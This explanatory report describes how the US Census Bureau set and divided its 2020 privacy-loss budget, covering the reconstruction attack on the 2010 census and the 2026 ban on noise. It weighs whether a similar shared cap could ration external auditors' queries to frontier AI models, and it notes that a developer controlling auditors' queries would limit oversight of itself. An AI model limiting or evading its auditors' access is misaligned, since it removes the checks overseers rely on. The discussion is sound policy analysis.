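# Privacy-loss budgets at statistical agencies as a model for capping auditors' queries to frontier AI

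## What a privacy-loss budget is and what a cap on auditors' queries would copy from it

A privacy-loss budget is a ceiling on how much an organisation may reveal about any one person when it publishes statistics from a confidential dataset. The organisation sets the ceiling, then divides it among everything it wants to publish. A table given a larger share is more accurate, and when the budget is used up, the organisation stops publishing from that dataset. The US Census Bureau, the best-known user of the method, applied it to the 2020 census. The method is based on differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy that computer scientists introduced in 2006.

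Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, pose a similar problem. In both cases a custodian holds secret information, outsiders need answers drawn from it, and each answer may reveal a little of it. The Bureau holds people's census responses, and states need population counts to draw electoral districts. An AI developer holds a model's training data and its weights (the numbers that training produced, which amount to the model itself), and customers, researchers and safety auditors need to query the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that outsiders can use even an API (the interface through which other programs send a model text and get text back) to work out characteristics of the model, extract training data or distil the model, which means training another model on its outputs.

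One possible response is to copy the Bureau by fixing a total number of queries and having someone divide them up. Whether this would work depends on why the Bureau's budget works, which takes some mathematics to explain.

### Differential privacy and epsilon

Answers that each look harmless can reveal private information when combined. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) gives the example of a company with 25 employees that publishes their average salary, $500,000. The company then hires a 26th employee, Rick, and updates the average to $505,000. Anyone can now compute 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 and learn that Rick earns $630,000.

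Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give two reasons why watching the questions and refusing the dangerous ones fails as a remedy. A refusal can itself reveal information, and if the questions come in a rich enough language, there may be no algorithm that can decide whether two of them form an attack.

Differential privacy leaves the questions alone and puts randomness into the answers. Let M be the procedure that turns data into a published result, D and D′ two datasets that differ by one person's record, and S any set of possible results. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every S,

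Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S).

Adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε measures the privacy loss. At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, so the result cannot depend on the data and is useless. At ε = 0.1, a result that had a 10% chance without Rick's record has at most about an 11% chance with it. At ε = 1, the limit is about 27%. A larger ε allows more accurate results but protects each person less. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows and however much computing power he has.

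The promise is narrower than it may sound. A medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer may raise a smoker's insurance premiums, and differential privacy counts this as no loss to him, because the study would have reached the same finding without his record. The definition separates what the public may learn about a population from what it may not learn about a person. (That separation has no obvious counterpart in an AI model, a difficulty that comes back below.)

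The definition also doesn't set a value for epsilon. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021), a handbook for users of its data, describes the choice as a policy decision. NIST, the US standards agency, calls differential privacy relatively mature but says a lack of standards can make it hard to use well.

### Noise on a count

The simplest way to meet the definition for a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise to the true count. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. A query's sensitivity is the most that one person can change the answer, which is 1 for a count. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by epsilon, so for a count it is 1/ε.

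Removing a person changes the true count by at most one, so the curve of possible published values shifts sideways by at most one. Because of the distribution's shape, a shift of one unit at scale 1/ε changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the limit set by the inequality.

The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, so a single count at ε = 1 carries noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. An agency might want to publish ten counts about the same residents, such as how many are over 65, how many rent and how many live alone. To keep the total epsilon at 1, it gives each count an epsilon of 0.1, and the noise on each grows tenfold.

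| | One count, ε = 1 | Ten counts sharing ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise on each count | about 1.4 | about 14 |
| Range that holds 95% of the noise | ±3 | ±30 |
| Standard deviation relative to a count of 50 | 3% | 28% |
| Standard deviation relative to a count of 5 million | 0.00003% | 0.0003% |

When ten counts share the budget, the count for a city block with a true figure of 50 is close to worthless, because the published number could easily be 30 or 70. The same noise would be negligible for a hypothetical state of 5 million. (The U.S. Census Bureau published the actual state totals for 2020 without noise.) The Bureau says that in its own system, the noise on a cell does not depend on how many people are in it, so small places and small groups bear the largest relative error.

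The agency divides epsilon by ten because one resident can appear in all ten counts. If it had published counts for ten age bands instead, each resident would fall into only one band, and every band could have used the full epsilon of 1. How much of the budget a set of releases uses depends on how much any one person can affect the whole set, and the number of figures published is a poor guide to that.

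### Composition, post-processing and why the budget is finite

The table relied on a rule called composition. If one release has a privacy loss of ε₁ and a second, with independent noise, has a loss of ε₂, then the two together have a loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. This is because the chance of seeing a particular pair of results is the product of the two separate chances. Removing one person changes the first chance by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it changes the product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). The same argument extends to any number of releases. More refined accounting, of the kind the Bureau used in 2020, gives a total that grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of releases when each has the same loss.

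A second rule is that post-processing, meaning any further use of a result that does not go back to the confidential data, adds no privacy loss. An agency can round its noisy counts or replace negative ones with zero, and anyone can use the published counts in any analysis. The agency therefore counts a published table against the budget only once, however many people use it.

Composition alone does not show that an agency must stop, because it gives only an upper bound, which might overstate the danger. A result that Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim published in 2003, three years before differential privacy existed, gives a stronger reason. It concerns a dataset of n people with one secret bit each, such as 1 for those who have a disease and 0 for those who do not. A query names a group of people and returns the number of 1s in the group, with an error of at most E.

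Suppose an attacker has the answer for every possible group. He searches for any list of n bits that agrees with all of the answers to within E. At least one such list exists, because the true list qualifies. For the group of people whose true bit is 0, the true count is zero, so the answer was at most E. The attacker's list agrees with that answer to within E, so it contains at most 2E wrong 1s. By the same reasoning, it contains at most 2E wrong 0s among the people whose true bit is 1, so it is wrong about at most 4E people in total. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, he has at least 960 of them right.

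A set of 1,000 people contains 2^1000 possible groups, too many to ask about each one. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that a feasible number of queries about random groups can recover nearly all the bits when the errors are much smaller than √n. For 10,000 people, that means errors well below 100.

Dwork and Roth write that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy", which they call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. The law applies to every method of protecting data, so a custodian can't avoid it by replacing differential privacy with another technique. The custodian has to give fewer answers or less accurate ones, and a finite budget forces that choice before publication. The law doesn't settle how large the budget should be. The Census Bureau's total for its 2020 redistricting file was 19.61, and the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census*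 (2023) notes that at such high values it is harder to know how much protection people actually get.

### The budget belongs to the data

*Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) defines a privacy budget as the largest privacy parameter allowed for a database to respond to queries. This definition doesn't depend on who is asking, which is useful when analysts might collude. Zhang and He (2023) consider this case in *DProvDB*, a system for sharing one confidential database among several analysts. If all the analysts secretly pool their answers, the combined privacy loss is at most the sum of their individual shares. If those shares add up to the total the custodian had already accepted, collusion can't push the loss above that total.

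A system that gives each user a separate budget loses this protection. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) describes such a service, in which one analyst's queries do not reduce what another may ask. The design depends on analysts not colluding. If twenty of them each have a budget of epsilon 1 and pool their results, the bound on their combined privacy loss is an epsilon of 20.

Ordinary per-account query limits on AI services have the same weakness. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) studies systems in which a language model answers from a store of private documents. It proves that k colluding accounts with n queries each are equivalent to a single analyst with k × n queries, so fifty colluding accounts limited to 1,000 queries each are equivalent to one account with a limit of 50,000. This always holds for accounts of the same customer, but it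 holds across customers only if their queries reach the same underlying store.

LinkedIn's system also resets its budgets at intervals. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* treats this as acceptable only if the underlying data changes at a similar pace. A monthly allowance for querying a model that stays the same all year would fail that condition, because the answers would accumulate from month to month and the year's total would be twelve allowances.

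### What an auditor does and what the cap would be

An external auditor is an organisation, independent of the developer, that tests a model or checks the developer's safety claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which defines frontier models as those no more than a year behind the state of the art, the auditor would check whether the company's statements about safety and security are true and measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. That could mean testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, confirming how much computing power went into training it, reading governance records, interviewing staff, or examining how well the company guards the weights against theft. Only part of this work involves querying a model. Goyal and colleagues treat the number of queries as one of three resources an auditor needs, along with computing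 power and depth of access to the model's internals, and find that an auditor can sometimes make up for a shortage of one with more of another.

The proposal would fix the total number of queries to a given frontier model. One allocator would divide that total among external auditors and all other users, and a party that had used up its share would have to stop. No developer appears to run such a scheme. The nearest suggestion is in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), which recommends giving evaluators access to sensitive material, such as a model's hidden reasoning, for a set period and "at a controlled query volume", to reduce the risk of large-scale extraction. Its precedent is the rate-limited access that OpenAI gave Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, to the internal reasoning of its models o3 and o4-mini. But this limit applies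 to one evaluator at a time and is not part of a total shared with other evaluators and paying customers.

For a cap to work as the census budget does, it would need to share four properties with it:

1. A measurable loss. The Bureau never rationed queries as such. It rationed epsilon, and one exact answer can cost more than a thousand noisy ones. A plain count of queries charges the same for a request to translate a menu as for a prompt designed to make the model recite its training data. A cap would need some measure of what an answer gives away, and before that a decision about which secret it protects. The definition of differential privacy protects one person's record while letting facts about the population through. An auditor wants facts about the model, and the model is what the developer is guarding.

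2. A loss that adds up. Composition lets the Bureau divide a total into shares and know that the shares cannot exceed it. Whether information drawn from a model behaves in this way is an open question at this point; the theorems above are about randomised answers from a dataset, and they do not carry over merely because both cases involve queries.

3. A single gate. Every statistic has to pass through the same accounts, because a release outside them undoes the guarantee. The Bureau made a few exceptions even so, among them the exact state totals, and the U.S. Census Bureau concedes that each is equivalent to assigning that statistic an infinite budget. For a model, the gate would have to cover every app, API and reseller through which anybody can reach it. A model whose weights are public has no gate.

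4. An allocator with authority. Someone must be able to set the total, divide it, and refuse a request when the share is gone. A committee inside the Bureau could do so because the Bureau held the data and had a legal duty to protect it. An AI developer has comparable control over its own closed model and could start tomorrow. But the auditors are there to check the developer, and if the developer also decides how many questions they may ask, it decides how closely they can look.

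## How the US Census Bureau divided its 2020 privacy-loss budget

### Rebuilding people's records from published tables

The Bureau adopted a privacy-loss budget after it successfully attacked the privacy protections on its own 2010 census. From that census it had released a sample of individual records, without names and with no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. It had also released tables containing more than 150 billion statistics, mostly for census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau maps, some of which have a single resident. It protected the tables mainly by swapping, which meant exchanging some households' records between areas before counting anything. Beyond that, it relied on the belief that a count reveals less than an individual record.

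Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested that belief by trying to rebuild the records from the tables. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, one table lists a single resident, who is White, another lists one White male aged 25 to 29, and a third lists one person who is not Hispanic. Together they give a full record of the block's only resident. For larger blocks, the team wrote each published count as an equation in the unknown records and used optimisation software to find whole-number solutions. They used 34 sets of tables and recovered block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

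Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables, so one that fits is not necessarily the true one. The Bureau's team had begun to study the same question in early 2019. For each block, it calculated the largest share of records that could differ between any two solutions. With ages grouped into 38 bands, that share was zero in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. Only one set of records fits the tables for each of those blocks, which anyone can confirm from public data. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of records could differ.

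An earlier run left out two of the 34 tables, both about race, and only 65% of blocks, with 82.9 million people, had a unique solution. Adding those tables exposed another 14.3 million people, the kind of accumulation that a privacy-loss budget limits.

The rebuilt records had no names, so the team matched them by block, sex and age to two files that did. One file came from four commercial data vendors, and only 37% of its records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age band. For the other, the team took those details from the census responses to simulate a very well-informed attacker. According to the National Academies, early results showed that the Bureau could confirm the race and ethnicity of 17% of the population with the commercial file and 58% with the census-based file.

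Those rates include many people whose race an attacker could have guessed from their neighbours'. More worryingly, the attack was right 95% of the time for 3.4 million people who were the only ones of their sex and age band in their block and whose race or ethnicity differed from the block's most common one. Guessing the most common answer would have been wrong for all of them.

Bureau staff did all this internally and checked their matches against confidential records that an outsider would not have. The National Academies know of no case in which an outsider identified anyone from the swapped tables. But the reconstruction needed no confidential data, and it showed that the Bureau had in effect published individual records that its rules forbade it to release. Those rules covered tables and records separately, and the Bureau now wanted a method that would measure the combined exposure from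 all its tables.

### The committee, the target and the rising total

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee chose the size of the privacy-loss budget, its division and the exceptions to it. The committee consists solely of senior career executives, according to the Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase*. Its stated aim, in the Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019), was to choose the lowest epsilon that would support users' legitimate needs.

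Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) confirm in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* that the committee generally set a minimum accuracy and asked its staff to minimise the privacy loss. This reverses the usual description of a budget, in which an agency fixes the privacy loss and then gets as much accuracy as it can.

The staff could not use the 2020 data to find good settings, because the settings would then have leaked information about those data. They used the 2010 records instead, and published the results as "demonstration data" that users could compare with the original 2010 tables. The first release, in October 2019, had an epsilon of 6, and releases in September and November 2020 had an epsilon of 4.5. The Bureau kept the budget low and nearly constant so that any improvement had to come from the algorithm. Users still found unacceptable errors in the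 November data, and the Bureau then began adjusting the budget.

It first needed a definition of "accurate enough". Redistricting set the terms, because the law gives a deadline for those data and because the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in how states draw districts, makes the racial composition of small areas important. The staff took areas with at least 500 people and required the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population to be within 5 percentage points of its true share at least 95% of the time. If 60% of a town's residents are Hispanic, the published figure should nearly always fall between 55% and 65%. ("True" here means the share in the Bureau's confidential file, which has counting errors of its own.)

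The Census Bureau made more than 600 experimental runs to find a budget that met this target, according to its *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets*. The runs varied which counts received noise, how the budget was split among them, and how much went to each level of geography. For each geographic level, staff first looked for the smallest budget that met the target when every other level had an unlimited budget. They then combined those budgets, starting with the nation and the states. They raised these two in proportion until the results met the target again, added the counties, and continued down to the blocks. This took about five months and produced an epsilon of 12.2.

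The Bureau released demonstration data with that budget in April 2021, and users asked for more accurate data on towns, tribal areas, race and ethnicity, and housing occupancy. In June the Census Bureau (2021) announced that the committee had set the budget at 19.61. The committee refused some users' requests for nearly perfect counts for individual blocks, saying that no working system of protection could provide them.

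| Data | Epsilon, person tables | Epsilon, housing tables | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, October 2019 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Demonstration, September and November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Demonstration, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final redistricting file, June 2021 decision | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

Epsilon is an exponent, so raising it from 12.2 to 19.61 loosens the limit on probability ratios by a factor of about 1,650. The April data had already met the redistricting target, so the last increase went mostly to other uses that people had requested after seeing the results. Nearly all of this feedback came from data users who wanted accuracy, so the committee itself had to weigh the interests of the people in the data.

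### Accounting in rho

The Bureau did its actual accounting in a different unit. Its first demonstration data used noise similar to the Laplace noise described earlier. The Bureau then switched to the discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers, which produces fewer extreme errors.

Gaussian noise can't satisfy the simple definition of differential privacy, because results far out in the tail can be any number of times more likely under one dataset than under another. A variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy takes into account that these results are extremely rare.

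Take any result the Bureau might publish, and compare its probability given the real data with its probability if one person's record were different. The logarithm of that ratio is the privacy loss for that result. Since the noise is random, the loss is random too. With ordinary Gaussian noise, it follows a bell curve with a mean of ρ (rho) and a variance of 2ρ, so one number describes the whole curve. When the Bureau publishes two results with independent noise, the means add and the variances add, so the two values of ρ simply add. That makes ρ easy to divide into shares. (The formal definition requires the Rényi divergence of order α, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, to be at most ρα for every α above 1.)

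To turn ρ back into the more familiar epsilon, the Bureau picks a small probability δ that the loss will exceed epsilon. A standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)).

The Bureau set δ at one in ten billion. At that δ, the April 2021 budget's total ρ of 1.095 converts to an epsilon of 11.14, and the final budget's ρ of 2.63 converts to about 18.2. The Bureau published higher totals, 12.2 and 19.61, because it converted the person and housing budgets separately and then added the two epsilons. Epsilon rises roughly with the square root of ρ, so ρ grew much faster than epsilon between the two budgets under either method.

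### How the TopDown Algorithm spends the budget

The redistricting file sorts people by type of residence, voting age, Hispanic origin and race. There are 2,016 possible combinations for each of 5.9 million blocks, or nearly 12 billion cells, most of them empty. A program that added noise to each block separately and then summed the blocks would give inaccurate totals for counties and states.

The TopDown Algorithm adds noise to separate counts at six levels: nation, state, county, tract (a neighbourhood of roughly 4,000 people), block group and block. Each level gets a share of the privacy-loss budget, and the shares must add up to the total because each resident is counted at every level. Every county can use the full county share because each resident belongs to only one county.

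The program then finds the national table of non-negative whole numbers that best fits the noisy national counts. It does the same for the states, requiring their tables to add up to the national one, and so on down to the blocks.

The next table shows how the Bureau divided the budget for person tables. This budget was ρ = 1.05 in the April data and ρ = 2.56 in the final file.

| Level | April 2021 share | Final share | April 2021 ρ | Final ρ |
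|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| State | 14.9% | 35.1% | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| County | 7.6% | 10.9% | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Tract | 5.0% | 16.8% | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Block group | 16.8% | 30.6% | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Block | 50.7% | 4.0% | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The total more than doubled, while the amount for blocks fell by about four-fifths. Abowd and colleagues explain that the block amount mainly controls how well the system hides where someone lives. The final settings therefore protected people's location better than the April settings, even though the overall epsilon rose by more than half. The staff could cut the block amount partly because they had redrawn the block groups inside the program to follow the boundaries of towns and other local governments, which wasted less of the budget.

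Within each level, the committee divided the budget again among particular counts. Counties received 10.9% of the person budget, and 76% of that went to total population, giving it a ρ of 0.213. For a count of this kind, the variance of the noise is 1/ρ, or 4.7, so the standard deviation is about 2.2 people and the average error should be about 1.7. When the staff ran the final settings on the 2010 data, the average error in county populations was 1.75. The Census Bureau estimated that ordinary counting mistakes in 2010 were far larger, at about 960 people per county.

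At block level, 96% of the share went to the most detailed table, which has all 2,016 combinations, and about 0.1% went to the voting-age count. At tract level, nearly half went to race by Hispanic origin. The largest single item, almost a third of the entire person budget, was the split of each state's population between tribal areas and everywhere else, which took 92% of the state-level share. Tribal areas often cross county lines, and their counts had been especially inaccurate in earlier versions. The housing budget covered only one kind of count, occupied versus vacant homes, and the committee put 43% of it into block groups and 36% into tracts.

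The final accuracy of the tables depends on the budget shares and also on how the results are fitted to whole, non-negative numbers. This fitting uses no budget, but it introduces errors that depend on the data. Because a count of zero can only go up, blocks that had housing but no residents gained 2.7 people on average in the test on 2010 data, and large blocks lost some to compensate. The staff could not calculate these errors beforehand, which is one reason they had to find the settings by experiment.

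### What the committee left outside the budget

The Census Bureau added no noise to three kinds of count: each state's total population, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters (such as prisons, nursing homes and dormitories) in each block. It did add noise to the number of people living in those group quarters.

The committee made these exceptions itself. The Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" for dividing seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Strictly, this meant only that noise must not change any state's number of seats. The committee decided that exact state totals were the simplest and most transparent way to ensure this, and accepted the risk. It exempted the address counts because the Bureau already gives them to local governments that help update its address list.

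The Bureau had once planned to keep many more counts exact. In 2017 it told its scientific advisers that these would include every block's total population and voting-age population, as in 2010. A year later it proposed dropping both, because fixing so many numbers weakened the privacy protection and made the computation harder. The committee did not decide until November 2020. Some state and local officials objected that a count without exact local totals could hardly be called a census.

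Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that the published ρ leaves out whatever the exact counts reveal, because the standard theory cannot measure it.

### How the budget shaped what the Bureau published

The Census Bureau released the redistricting file first, in August 2021. The Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, the main source for local age, household and housing figures, followed in May 2023. The Bureau then released two files on detailed race and ethnic groups, in September 2023 and August 2024, and after those a supplement that links people to their households. It had released everything by October 2024. The releases from the 2010 census took about two years.

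*Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (Cumings-Menon, Ashmead and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Census Bureau made the tables in this file agree with the redistricting results it had already published. Reusing those results saved privacy-loss budget, but it also bound the Bureau to earlier choices. When users asked for better figures on the ages of people in group quarters, the Bureau could improve them only a little, because of settings it had already fixed for redistricting.

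The committee repeated much the same process for this second file. The Census Bureau released demonstration data in March 2022. In the accompanying newsletter, *Just Released*, staff warned that some tables would miss their accuracy targets and asked for comments on how to divide the budget. The last comment period drew 11 comments. In October 2022 the committee approved small budget increases for particular tables, such as those on same-sex couples and children's ages. According to the National Academies, the combined epsilon for the first two files rose from 40 in the March 2022 version to 53 in the final one.

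The Bureau also published less than it had in 2010:

- The main demographic file has 36 tables for blocks, down from 73, and 19 for tracts, down from 28.
- In 2010 the file on detailed race and ethnic groups had 61 tables for tracts. Its two successors have two tables each.
- Tables that link people to their households, such as those on children in particular kinds of family, had been due to cover areas within states. The Bureau cut the supplement back to the nation and the states.

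For the detailed race files, the Bureau also decided how much to publish about each group based on the group's size. *SafeTab-P* (Haney, Berghel and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that produces a detailed breakdown by age and sex for large groups, but little more than a total for small ones. *SafeTab-H* (Sexton, Berghel and colleagues, 2024) describes the separate algorithm for households.

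These cuts and delays had other causes besides the budget. The pandemic held up the first releases. The Bureau moved detailed ethnic groups such as German and Chinese out of the main file because they would have made the computation too large. The household tables need more noise or a different algorithm, because one person changes a count of people by at most one but can change a whole household's record. The National Academies blamed most of the later delay on the Bureau adopting an untested method late and without a backup plan. A better-prepared agency might have imposed the same budget with far less disruption.

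### A running total and an overstated one

The 2019 memorandum described a global budget for the census, from which later publications would draw, but the National Academies found that the Bureau never set one. The committee approved an amount for each product in turn, and the census total was the sum of those amounts. The Census Bureau's *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* (2024) likewise gives the overall protection as the combined ρ of the individual releases.

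The Bureau later released the first of the detailed race files with a ρ of 19.776, more than seven times that of the redistricting file. A year after that, it halved the figure to 9.888, after a new mathematical proof showed that the Bureau had overestimated the loss. The revision did not change the published data or their errors.

Su, Su and Wang (2025), in *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private*, found a similar gap between the stated and actual privacy loss in the TopDown Algorithm. The Bureau had approximated its whole-number noise with a continuous bell curve, which made its bound on the loss looser than necessary. They analyzed the noise exactly and showed that part of the budget went unused at every geographic level. At a δ of one in a hundred billion, the true epsilon was below the stated one by 8.50% for states and up to 13.76% for blocks. The Bureau could have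 cut the variance of the noise by 15% to 25%, depending on the level, and kept practically the same guarantee.

The calculation, however, uses a budget division that the Bureau released in August 2022 for demonstration data, and it assumes equal noise across all ten sets of counts at each level. In the redistricting file, at least, the noise was very unequal. When Su and colleagues combined all the levels, the possible cut in variance shrank to 8.59%. Even so, both corrections came after the Bureau had published data with more noise than its stated guarantee required. An allocator that relies on a cautious upper bound will turn down some requests it could safely have met.

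### How far one census can be a guide

The 2020 census is good evidence that a committee can divide a budget in fine detail, down to 0.1% of one level's share for one kind of count, and defend the result with measurements. The final settings met the redistricting target even in towns of 200 to 249 people. But the committee had three advantages: the Bureau knew which tables it wanted, it had the previous census to practise on, and each published table served every user at once. The Bureau's plan required it to define all its products in advance, which an auditor who chooses each question based on the last answer could not do.

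The evidence that a committee can hold to a fixed total is much weaker. The Bureau's committee raised its figure when users complained, and never adopted a total for the census as a whole. No second committee divided a budget for the same data differently, so it's impossible to tell from the record whether central allocation did better than another arrangement would have. Economists have a theory of how large such a budget should be, but Abowd and colleagues found very little guidance on how to divide one among competing uses, and settled most of the division by trial and error.

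## Objections to the Census budget and the 2026 ban on statistical noise

The Bureau finished publishing the 2020 census in September 2024. About twenty months later the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned random noise from all of the Bureau's new statistics. People who had to use the 2020 data had objected to the noise for years, and some of their objections were sound.

### Whether the threat justified the noise

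Critics complained that the Bureau had made its statistics worse to prevent an attack that no outsider was known to have carried out. Ron Jarmin, the Bureau's deputy director, acknowledged in February 2019 that the data from its own simulated attack had limited accuracy. But the National Academies point out that Bureau executives were also presenting that attack as strong grounds for abandoning swapping.

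Outsiders could not check the experiment either. The National Academies' panel never received the full method and worked from presentations and court affidavits. The Bureau has since published the method. The finding that many blocks have only one possible set of records is a good answer to the charge of guesswork. The Bureau also argued that attackers' data would improve. In later work, it counted ages for people over 21 as matching if they were within two to five years, and reported confirmed match rates of 90% or more.

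Part of the disagreement is over the word "identify." Census law forbids employees to release data that could identify an individual, but it doesn't define the term. If it means attaching a name or address to a record, the 2010 tables were probably acceptable. The Bureau reads it more broadly, to also cover tables that a neighbor could use to work out a person's race. Under that reading, the Bureau had to change its methods. Measuring match rates can't show which reading is right.

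### Blocks with residents and no homes

Other complaints were about contradictory data rather than the law. The redistricting file listed some blocks with residents but only vacant homes, and others with occupied homes but no residents. The TopDown Algorithm caused these contradictions by adding noise to the person and housing tables separately and never reconciling them.

A committee of state officials who work with the Bureau on population estimates had noticed such results in the demonstration data. In 2020 the committee proposed that the Bureau publish exact counts of occupied homes and put at least one person in each. The Bureau did not adopt the proposal, which would have added constraints to a program that already had trouble meeting its existing ones. The Bureau advised users to combine blocks and not to calculate household sizes from the file. At least two companies now offer versions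 of the data with the oddities smoothed out.

It's less clear that the data as a whole were worse than in 2010. Kenny and colleagues documented inaccuracies in the redistricting data in 2021, but in a 2023 comparison that the National Academies quote, they found the TopDown Algorithm's output about as accurate as swapped data. The errors were generally no larger than other census errors, though they could be substantial for places with few people. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines, a privacy researcher who defends the 2020 method, argues that the numbers did get less accurate but that the errors also became much easier to see. The Bureau had kept the share of swapped households secret, but for the 2020 census it published its code and how it divided the budget.

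Towns did lose one thing for certain. Swapping had left the number of people in each area unchanged, and the new method did not.

The budget also hampered people trying to check the census itself. The Bureau published figures on how the count went in each tract, using a small epsilon of 3. For homes that had not responded on their own, the figures include the percentages counted through a household member, through someone else such as a neighbor, and through government records. Those three percentages should add up to roughly 100 in every tract, but in the published data their sum varies widely.

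JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, had recommended spending none of the privacy-loss budget on local quality figures. The National Academies, assigned to assess the census, said that neither they nor any other evaluator could do so properly without noise-free local figures, and they found it hard to imagine a plausible attack using them. This is the closest parallel in the census record to a cap on auditors' queries, because the Census Bureau was most restrictive with the figures that outsiders needed to judge its work.

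### Alabama's lawsuit

Republican officials in Alabama sued in 2021 to keep the noise out of the redistricting data. The Bureau's chief scientist, John Abowd, responded with sworn statements about the simulated attack. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, the state eventually dropped the case, and mapmakers across the country drew their districts from the noisy data. The suit ended without a final judgment on whether the noise was lawful.

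America First Legal, a group co-founded by President Trump's deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, sued in 2025 to force the Bureau to issue new 2020 results. A three-judge court ruled that the group had sued too late. The group has refiled its case, which still challenges another of the Bureau's statistical techniques. Removing the noise would not have moved any House seats between states, because the Bureau added no noise to the state totals.

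### The National Academies' verdict

The National Academies objected to the Bureau's decision to continue with differential privacy after it had become clear that the method would struggle to deliver timely and useful data, but they declined to judge the method in general. In their view, a statistical agency's first duty is to produce good statistics, and it promises confidentiality partly so that people will answer its questions. They also doubted that the final budgets gave much protection, which would mean the public had put up with delays and noise for little benefit.

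For 2030 they recommended exact population totals for every unit of government. They also wanted the Bureau to weigh plausible harms against the data's usefulness, and to welcome penalties for data users who deliberately disclose confidential information. The Bureau's staff admitted underestimating how hard it would be to communicate with users, and began work on error estimates that ordinary users could apply. The Bureau's director said he was seriously considering an independent review.

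Britain's statistical office tested differential privacy on mortality data and concluded that independent noise suits a limited set of outputs known in advance. For its 2021 census it instead combined swapping and suppression with the "cell key" method, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics developed. Each person's record carries a fixed random number, and the sum of those numbers in a table cell determines the noise for that cell. The same group of people always gets the same noise, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a question and averaging the answers. Britain's task was easier than the US Census Bureau's, however, because its smallest census areas contain at least 100 people.

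### What the 2026 order bans

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), known as DAO 216-26, took effect on 4 June 2026. It applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis and ranks three kinds of protection.

| Method | Definition in the order | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Reducing detail, for example by rounding, grouping or giving ranges | Preferred for all products |
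| Suppression | Redacting certain values | Last resort, if the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability |
| Noise infusion | Adding random values to certain entries | None |

The Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, an internal committee of 12, decided that swapping counts as noise infusion because it changes the values in people's records. The order therefore rules out swapping, the method used from 1990 to 2010, as well as the method used in 2020. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, report that some random methods are still allowed because they leave the underlying records intact. One is probabilistic rounding, in which chance decides whether a 13 becomes a 10 or a 15. According to Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, the Bureau cannot use this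 method for the 2030 census and needs approval from the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee to use it for anything else. That committee previously divided the privacy-loss budget.

The ban covers what the Bureau itself disseminates, such as tables for county planners. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* explains that outside researchers who use confidential records at a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a secure government facility, may still protect their own reports with noise. Bureau employees may also use noise, including differential privacy, in journal articles, working papers and conference talks if they add a disclaimer that the views are their own.

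The order does not affect data already published. It also allows a temporary exception for employment statistics that depend on records from the states. About a dozen of those states require noise in their agreements with the Bureau. The order does not override any law, so the Bureau's legal duty of confidentiality remains.

### The argument over accuracy

The Department says it acted to protect accuracy and public trust. Its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the Department's statistics, but she did not respond when asked for examples, Michigan Public reported. At a statisticians' conference in August, Bureau leaders added that noise is hard to explain to users. By contrast, people can see a blank cell or a rounded number and allow for it.

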